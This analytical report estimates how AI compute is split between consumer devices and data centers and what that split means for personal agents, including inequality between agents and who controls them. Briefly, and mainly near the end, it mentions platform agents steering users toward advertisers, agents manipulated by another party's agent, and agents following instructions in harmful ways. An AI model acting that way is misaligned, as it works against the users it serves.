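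Devices have their largest lead in memory, but the memory total is also the least meaningful one. A 72-chip GB200 system can use its 13.4 terabytes as a single pool. Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so the system could hold 26 copies. The phones' 33 exabytes are split into pieces of about 6 gigabytes, each partly filled by the operating system and the owner's apps. More than 80 average phones would have to pool all their memory to hold one copy of the model, and mobile connections are far too slow for them to run it at a useful speed.

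The table does not count the ordinary memory in data center servers. Epoch AI found that AI chips used over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory (the fastest type) made in 2025.

### When data centers overtook devices

Consumer hardware had about 80% of GPU capacity in early 2023. Data centers then grew quickly. Epoch AI's sales figures add up to 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2023, 6.9 million by the end of 2024 and 20 million by the end of 2025.

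The computing power of devices has also grown, but more slowly. About 300 million phones with fast NPUs enter use each year, adding some 6 million H100e, and PCs and gaming cards add another 2 million or so. Together they increase the device total by about 25% a year, which implies that devices had about 33 million H100e at the end of 2025, when data centers had about 16 million running.

If devices have *D* and data centers have *C*, and they multiply by *g* and *G* each year, the number of years until they are level is

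*t* = ln(*D* / *C*) / ln(*G* / *g*)

If *D* = 33, *C* = 16, *g* = 1.25 and data centers triple every year, *t* is 0.83 years and the crossing falls in late October 2026. Data centers seem to be growing a little more slowly than that. If they grow 2.6-fold a year, *t* is 0.99 years and the crossing falls at the end of December.

The formula also shows why errors in the estimates affect the date when data centers overtake devices less than they affect the shares. Doubling the estimate for devices would delay that date by only 11 months. With the low values for devices, data centers overtook them in January 2026, and with the high values they will do so in the autumn of 2027. The most likely date is the last quarter of 2026.

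Data centers probably haven't passed devices in bandwidth yet. If data centers continue to grow 2.6-fold a year and devices' bandwidth grows 10% a year, data centers will take the lead in late 2027. By the same calculation, they would pass devices in memory in early 2030, but that date is doubtful because memory makers don't expect to open much new factory capacity before 2028.

### Who does the work

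The work done is roughly the installed capacity multiplied by the share of time the hardware runs AI models and by the share of its peak performance it reaches while running them.

| | Devices | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 41 million H100e | 42 million H100e |
| Share of time running AI | 2% | 60% |
| Share of peak arithmetic reached | 1% | 30% |
| Work done, as H100s at full speed | 8,200 | 7.6 million |

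The 2% figure assumes that every phone, PC and gaming card is used for AI for half an hour a day, which is a high estimate for most of them. Generating text for one user takes about 0.6% of a 40-TOPS phone's arithmetic capacity. Reading prompts or editing photos takes more, so 1% is a plausible average across these tasks.

Data centers reach a much higher share of peak performance because they batch requests. Epoch AI compared a theoretical model of inference with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips. The model fit best with chips reaching 65% of peak arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the bottleneck, and 30% of peak memory bandwidth when memory was. Real services are seldom as well tuned as these tests, so the table uses about half of the 65%. The table's 60% for time in use is a guess.

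By this estimate, devices do about 0.1% of the world's AI arithmetic. About half of OpenAI's compute goes to research and training. If that is typical, devices do about 0.2% of the world's AI inference.

Devices' share of the work would be much larger, at 14%, under assumptions that favor them at every step. In this case, devices have 77 million H100e, run AI 7% of the time (the rate at which people used their PCs in 2007) and reach 5% of their peak performance. Data centers have 33 million H100e, are busy a third of the time and reach 15% of their peak. For devices to do half the work, nearly everyone would have to use on-device AI for hours a day, with software that kept the chips much busier than text generation does.

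The two estimates are sensitive to different inputs. The largest uncertainty in the estimate of installed operations is the data-center total, whose range spans 17 million H100e. How phones with slower NPUs are rated and the number of gaming cards each change the devices' total by 9 or 10 million. Those uncertainties are minor in the estimate of work done. There, the share of peak performance that devices reach could change their result fivefold, and the time they spend on AI could change it three- or fourfold. There is no good public data on either.

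### Where people's requests go

Cloud companies publish some figures on how many tokens they process. Google said in 2026 that it processed 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its services, according to Epoch AI. That count very likely includes both the text given to its models and the text they generated. The research firm Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both figures had been growing about tenfold a year.

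No comparable count seems to exist for phones and PCs, but we can work out how much phones would have to generate to match the clouds. In a typical request, a model reads about eight tokens for each one it writes, so about 560 million of the clouds' 5 billion tokens a second would be written ones. To match that, each of the 800 million phones with a fast NPU would have to generate 60,000 tokens a day, which takes 25 minutes at 40 tokens a second. The phones could do it, although with models far smaller than the ones many cloud services use.

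People probably don't use their phones this way. If each fast phone generated 1,000 tokens a day, enough for dozens of short message summaries, phones would produce about 9 million tokens a second, or under 2% of all AI-generated text. The real number could be several times higher or lower. Cloud traffic is growing about tenfold a year, so on-device use would have to grow as fast to keep its share.

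The heaviest users depend almost entirely on data centers. In one month, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. At 40 tokens a second, a phone would need seven hours to write that much, and it would first have to read more than 20 million tokens of code and documents.

Sharing chips also lets a cloud service run on little hardware per person. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used half of its compute, about 870,000 H100e, for inference. That is 1.7 TOPS for each of its billion or so users, about a twentieth of the rating of a recent iPhone's NPU. A flagship phone therefore has far more peak computing power than OpenAI has per user, but OpenAI's chips are in use for much more of the day and run a much larger model.

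### Sales targets and forecasts

The figures that device makers publish give little indication of where AI runs. Samsung, for example, expected to put AI features in more than 400 million Galaxy devices by the end of 2025, according to Access Partnership's *AI beyond data centers* (2025). That number counts every device with the features, whether or not anyone uses them, and some AI features on phones send requests to a data center.

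Forecasts of a shift to devices often come from companies that would gain from it. Chip makers want people to replace phones and PCs that lack a fast NPU, and device makers want a reason to charge more. Access Partnership, a consultancy that works for businesses and governments, makes a detailed case for on-device AI. It predicts that by 2030 the world will need 32.8 × 10^30 operations a year for inference and that data centers will be able to supply only 14.1 × 10^30. It proposes that devices fill the gap of 18.7 × 10^30.

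Even running at full speed day and night, the 41 million H100e in today's consumer devices would perform only about 2.6 × 10^30 operations a year, or 14% of the gap. If their capacity keeps growing 25% a year, they could cover a third of it by 2030, again running nonstop. At the rates of use in the table above, they would supply less than 0.01% of it.

Access Partnership also expects on-device AI to cut power use by up to 90%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that an iPhone and a busy data-center chip produced about as many correct answers per unit of energy, which doesn't support a saving that large.

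## What the shares imply for personal agents

If everyone had an equal share of the world's data-center AI chips, each person would have about as much computing power as the average phone provides. OpenAI has even less per user. These averages understate what one user can draw on, because people share the chips and few need them at the same moment. They also don't show which model an agent runs or who controls it.

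### Compute per person and per user

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e for data centers by the end of 2025, or one for every 400 or so of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. By late 2026 the total was about 42 million, or one for every 195 people.

Each of OpenAI's chips serves more people. Assuming OpenAI used half of its fleet, or about 870,000 H100e, to serve around a billion users at the end of 2025, it had about 1,150 users per H100e. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* gave a figure of over 900 million weekly users in February 2026, which would lower the ratio to about 1,030. Labs may spend less than half of their compute on users, which would raise it. Less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). With that split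 and a billion users, OpenAI would have had at least 1,700 users per H100e.

OpenAI's share per user has grown since then. According to Epoch AI, some outside forecasters expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. If all the new chips are Blackwells, that would equal 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. Half of that would provide one H100e for every 300 to 370 users.

| | Fraction of an H100 | Peak 8-bit TOPS |
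|---|---|---|
| All data-center chips, per person, end of 2025 | 1/410 | 5 |
| All data-center chips, per person, late 2026 | 1/195 | 10 |
| OpenAI's serving chips, per user, end of 2025 | 1/1,150 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI's serving chips, per user, late 2026 | 1/370 to 1/300 | 5–7 |
| Average phone | 1/210 | 9.5 |
| Recent iPhone | 1/57 | 35 |
| Gaming PC with an RTX 5070 | 1/8 | 247 |

At the end of 2025, the owner of the gaming PC had over 140 times as much peak computing power as OpenAI had per user. Each user's equal share of an H100's memory would have been about 70 megabytes, too little to hold a useful language model.

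OpenAI can still serve a billion people because most of them aren't using ChatGPT at any given moment. Someone who uses it for ten minutes a day needs the chips for 1/144 of the day. If requests arrived evenly around the clock, that person could have about an eighth of an H100e during those ten minutes, as much as the RTX 5070 provides.

Agents make computing power harder to share, because an agent that works in the background all day needs its share the whole time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in June 2026 that only 10 to 20 million people were using agents and that computing power was already in short supply, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*.

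### How many agents each holder can run

Suppose that everyone runs the same small model. The count below rests on these assumptions:

- **Model:** It has 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each, which take up 8 GB.
- **Context:** Each agent keeps 8,192 tokens in memory, which takes 0.54 GB with Llama 3.1 8B.
- **Pace:** Each agent writes at least 8.4 tokens a second. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour workday.
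- **Speed of the chips:** They reach 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, as in the tests of Kimi K2.5 described earlier.
- **Rent:** A Blackwell chip, equal to 2.5 H100e, costs $4.30 an hour. This is the 2025 price of $3.30 plus the 30% increase of early 2026.

Under these assumptions, data-center chips and gaming cards run out of memory before they become too slow. A chip with *M* gigabytes can therefore run

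*N* = (*M* − 8) / 0.54

agents at once. An H100 can run 134, as before, and each agent gets 12 or 13 tokens a second.

| Holder | Hardware or budget | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Phone owner | iPhone 16 Pro, with the model cut to 4 bits | 1 at best |
| Household with a common gaming PC | RTX 5070, 12 GB | 7 |
| Household with the best gaming card | RTX 5090, 32 GB | 44 |
| Subscriber | $200 a month, spent on rented chips | about 20 |
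| Firm with 500 employees | $200 a month per employee | about 10,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 870,000 H100e for serving users | about 120 million |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | 2.7 to 3.3 million H100e for serving users | about 400 million |

Longer contexts reduce these numbers sharply. With 32,000 tokens per agent, an H100 could run about 33 agents and the RTX 5070 only one.

Few people would spend $200 a month on such a small model. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) gives prices for two larger ones. GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, and GPT-5.6 Terra costs ten times as much. If an agent reads eight tokens for each one it writes, the total cost per million tokens written, including the reading, is $2.80 with Luna and $28 with Terra.

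$200 a month pays for one Terra agent or ten Luna agents, each working eight hours every day and writing 240,000 tokens a day. Before OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July 2026, the same amount would have paid for only two Luna agents. Subscriptions usually have usage limits instead of a price per token, so they may allow more or less than this.

Human thinking speed may also be the wrong measure. On tests by METR, an organization that measures what tasks AI can complete, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour workday. At that rate, $200 a month spent on Luna would buy between a third of a workday and three workdays of labor each day.

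Epoch AI combined both measures to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run in the autumn of 2025. It assumed that 480,000 H100e served users and produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. The median estimate was 7 million workers, or about 15 per H100e, each doing a day's work every day. The 90% interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million workers.

Other methods give lower numbers. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labor, or six workers per chip. Epoch also mentions an older approach that divides a fleet's computing power by that of a human brain, which would give OpenAI only about 100,000 workers. Epoch's and Milkweed's figures apply only to tasks the models can already do.

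At Epoch's figure of 15 workers per H100e, the chips that served OpenAI's users at the end of 2025 could have run about 13 million agents. That is close to the number of people Brockman said were using agents six months later. The uncertainty interval is so wide that the match may be luck, but it is consistent with his complaint that compute is scarce.

OpenAI's own staff use far more than an equal share. Its research organization uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, according to *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026).

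### A GPU for every person

Brockman has suggested a much larger share for each person. In a 2025 interview he said that ideally everyone would have a dedicated GPU, so that AI could keep working while its users slept. TechRadar's *You really want every person to have their own dedicated GPU* reports that he had 10 billion GPUs in mind.

If each of the world's 8.2 billion people had a Blackwell chip, the chips would need about 17 terawatts, not counting cooling. That is around five times the average output of all the world's power plants. At $43,000 each, the chips would cost about $350 trillion, roughly three times what the world economy produces in a year.

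At 2,090 watts each, ten billion Blackwell chips would need about 21 terawatts of electricity, or 0.02 petawatts. TechRadar's claim that billions of GPUs would require petawatts is therefore far too high. OpenAI's plans support the lower figure: its agreement with Nvidia equated 10 gigawatts with "millions of GPUs" (OpenAI, 2025), and that much power would run 4.8 million chips at the same wattage.

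By the spring of 2026, Brockman still called a GPU per person "a good baseline" but said it was "not in anyone's cards", according to Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Instead, he spoke of 10 million GPUs, or perhaps 50 million. Fifty million would be about one for every 160 people.

Giving every person an agent would take much less hardware than giving every person a GPU. At 15 agents per H100e, it would take about 560 million H100e, or 13 times what data centers had in late 2026. If data center capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that level in a little under three years, though many of the chips would be used for other work. The requirement is very uncertain, ranging across Epoch's interval from 13 million H100e, which is less than the world already has, to 10 billion, which is more than one per person.

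### Where personal agents run in 2026

A personal agent has at least two parts, which can run on different computers. A program keeps the user's instructions and notes, opens files and carries out actions, and a language model decides what to do next. The program needs little computing power and can run on almost any PC, while the model needs most of the memory and computation.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues list several free, open-source agents designed to run on personal devices, including OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and OpenJarvis. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, and the user chooses the model. If that model is Claude or GPT, each step of a task sends text to a data center, even though the agent's files stay on the computer. OpenJarvis puts more emphasis on running the model locally too.

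Apple's and Google's assistants run small models on the phone for jobs such as summarizing messages, and send harder requests to data centers. Apple says it designed its servers for this work so that even its own staff cannot read the requests.

OpenAI's assistants run their models in data centers but increasingly act on the user's own machine. Brockman told Kim that OpenAI's Codex can sort email and answer work messages. A feature called Chronicle tracks what the user does on screen and turns it into memories for the agent.

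The device therefore often holds the user's files and carries out the agent's actions, but the reasoning usually happens elsewhere. This fits the earlier estimate that devices do about 0.2% of the world's inference.

### What happens when the provider changes the terms

A provider can raise its price. Prices have mostly fallen in the past few years. Big Technology reports that Brockman expects them to keep falling but also thinks the best models will always be the most expensive. Someone who always wants the best model may therefore never see their bill fall. If Luna's price returned to its level before the July cut, the user with ten agents would have to stop eight of them or pay $1,000 a month.

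A provider can also ration use. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that without enough compute people would have to choose between uses such as researching a cure for cancer and offering free education (Salian, *NVIDIA, OpenAI Announce ‘the Biggest AI Infrastructure Deployment in History’*). OpenAI already rations compute internally, and outside customers have no part in the discussions about who gets it, which Brockman told Kim are the most intense at the company.

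Finally, a model can become unavailable, as Anthropic's two best models did for 19 days in June 2026 on the US government's orders. During that time, Anthropic's Mike Krieger said he didn't know what would happen to one of them, Fable 5, or why the government had singled it out. Users could hardly plan around the interruption if the company couldn't say when the model would return.

How much users lose depends on where the rest of the agent is. If the agent's program and notes are on their own computer, they can connect another model and carry on, perhaps after rewriting some instructions. If the provider also stores the agent's memory of them, they may have to start again.

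A downloaded model is a useful backup, but local models failed most of the longer agent tasks described earlier. A household that had to rely on one could probably still use it to sort mail and draft replies, but might have to put off a complicated insurance claim.

### Will individuals be outnumbered?

Some writers worry that organizations with more compute will have more and better agents than individuals and will use them to get their way. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) separates this advantage into three parts: whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. It also warns that people can have access to a model and still lack a working agent, because only a few providers have the software that makes a model useful for long tasks.

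OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* similarly warns that AI could "deepen and compound incumbents’ advantages" if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents.

The best evidence for this concern is about the quality of agents, not their number. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who each had a $100 budget from Anthropic. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

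In the mixed markets, people whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

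People did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent, and they rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was small and all the participants worked for one company, so the exact amounts may not apply elsewhere. But because the models were randomly assigned, the evidence that the better model caused the better deals is fairly convincing.

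*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites other early studies in which the weaker agent loses. It mentions two proposed remedies, a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability, but says an easy solution is unlikely. It also leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than existing inequality.

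The compute figures support part of this concern, because a few companies own most of the chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have run 17 million times as many small agents as a household with an RTX 5070.

But the ratio of chips does not measure relative influence. Those 120 million agents would amount to only one for every nine OpenAI users, and the users would mostly tell them what to do. The household has seven agents to itself, so it is far outnumbered by OpenAI as a whole but well equipped compared with a single OpenAI user.

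If a firm with 10,000 agents has a million customers and each has one agent, the customers' agents outnumber the firm's by 100 to 1. But the firm can direct all its agents toward one goal, while its customers would have to organize to do the same.

Having more agents matters most where volume decides the outcome, such as buying up concert tickets or flooding a public consultation with comments. It matters much less in a dispute over one bill, where the contract, the law and the quality of the argument count for more. The compute figures don't measure how many of an individual's dealings are of each kind.

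### Can cheap AI give everyone enough?

On a more optimistic view, people do not need a large share of the world's compute because the amount of AI they can afford is growing quickly. OpenAI predicts that individuals and small businesses will gain abilities that only much larger organizations used to have. According to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman predicts AI will let small teams match the output*, Brockman has written that small teams can now do work that used to take much larger ones. In *Sora update #1*, Altman suggests that people may eventually regard access to AI as a human right.

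All three remarks come from a company that sells access to AI, but independent data support the claim about falling prices. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, based on five tests of math, science and games of skill. If that continued, a task that costs $200 today would cost about $15 in a year.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues make a related argument for local models by comparing them to the first personal computers, which never had to outperform mainframes. People began to move work from mainframes to PCs once a PC could do what they needed within its limited power supply. By this reasoning, a phone has to be good enough for its owner's tasks but does not have to match a data center.

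Households can also combine local models with paid ones. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, expects businesses to use the most expensive models mainly to manage and review the work of cheaper ones, according to Big Technology. A household could similarly have a local model draft a letter and pay for a better one to check it.

The figures in this section support the optimistic view for tasks of fixed difficulty. For $200 a month a person can already have ten modest agents working full days, and one is probably enough to keep track of bills and appointments. But $200 a month is far more than most people in the world can spend on software. Of the more than 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in February 2026, about 50 million had a consumer subscription.

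Falling prices help less when two sides compete, because both can buy more. If prices fall 13-fold, the subscriber and the firm can each run 13 times as many agents for the same money. In Project Deal, the people with Haiku did worse because others had Opus, and a cheaper Haiku would not have helped them.

### Does control matter more than chips?

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) is concerned more with whose interests agents serve than with how many agents people have. It starts with companies that already stand between people and what they want online, such as Amazon in shopping and Google in search. These companies deal with both buyers and sellers, set the rules and take a share of the value, whereas a lawyer represents one side.

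Kapoor and colleagues use the term "platform agent" for an agent that a large platform company controls. Such an agent might have as much knowledge of its user as a close friend, yet steer them toward the company's own products or those of advertisers. Switching to a competitor's agent would be hard because the new agent would lack years of knowledge about the user. The researchers expect most early agents to be platform agents, since the large platforms already have the users, the data and a need to earn back what they have spent on AI.

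The alternative is an "agent advocate", which works only for its user and runs on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could compare sellers across many sites, combine feeds from several social networks or detect attempts to track its user.

A user could have a generous share of OpenAI's chips and still face a conflict of interest. Friar writes that advertising supports free access to ChatGPT. This gives OpenAI a reason to consider advertisers' interests as well as the user's, though it does not prove that ChatGPT favors advertisers.

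Chips also do not help if a website blocks the agent. Someone with an RTX 5090 can run 44 small agents at home, but a shopping site can shut out all of them. Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to stop large platforms from blocking users' agents, and perhaps to make platforms provide a direct connection for them. They also propose credentials that identify an agent and who is responsible for it, and clearinghouses that check transactions between agents for fraud. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* expresses the same hope that personal agents could reduce the power of online platforms.

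In 2025 they thought that agent advocates would be unable to run on people's own devices "for some time", and the later tests of local models mostly support this. They concluded that affordable computing power would be as important as open models, so they call for broad public access to compute and to models that no platform owns. But governments and public universities own only about 0.4% to 1.2% of the world's AI compute and already use most of it for science, so a public service for millions of personal agents would need a lot of new or rented capacity.

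Kapoor and colleagues also consider several objections. People may prefer platform agents because they are convenient, just as hundreds of millions use the big companies' chatbots although others exist. Earlier attempts to build decentralized alternatives to the platforms have often failed. A company that starts by making agent advocates could later decide it earns more from advertisers. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents can make it easier to leave a platform, which earlier alternatives could not do, and that any move toward agents that serve users is an improvement.

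Another objection is that no one yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal. Even a model that runs entirely on its owner's PC can misunderstand instructions or follow them in harmful ways, and a dishonest seller's agent may manipulate it. Owning the hardware protects people from a provider that changes its terms, but not from these failures.
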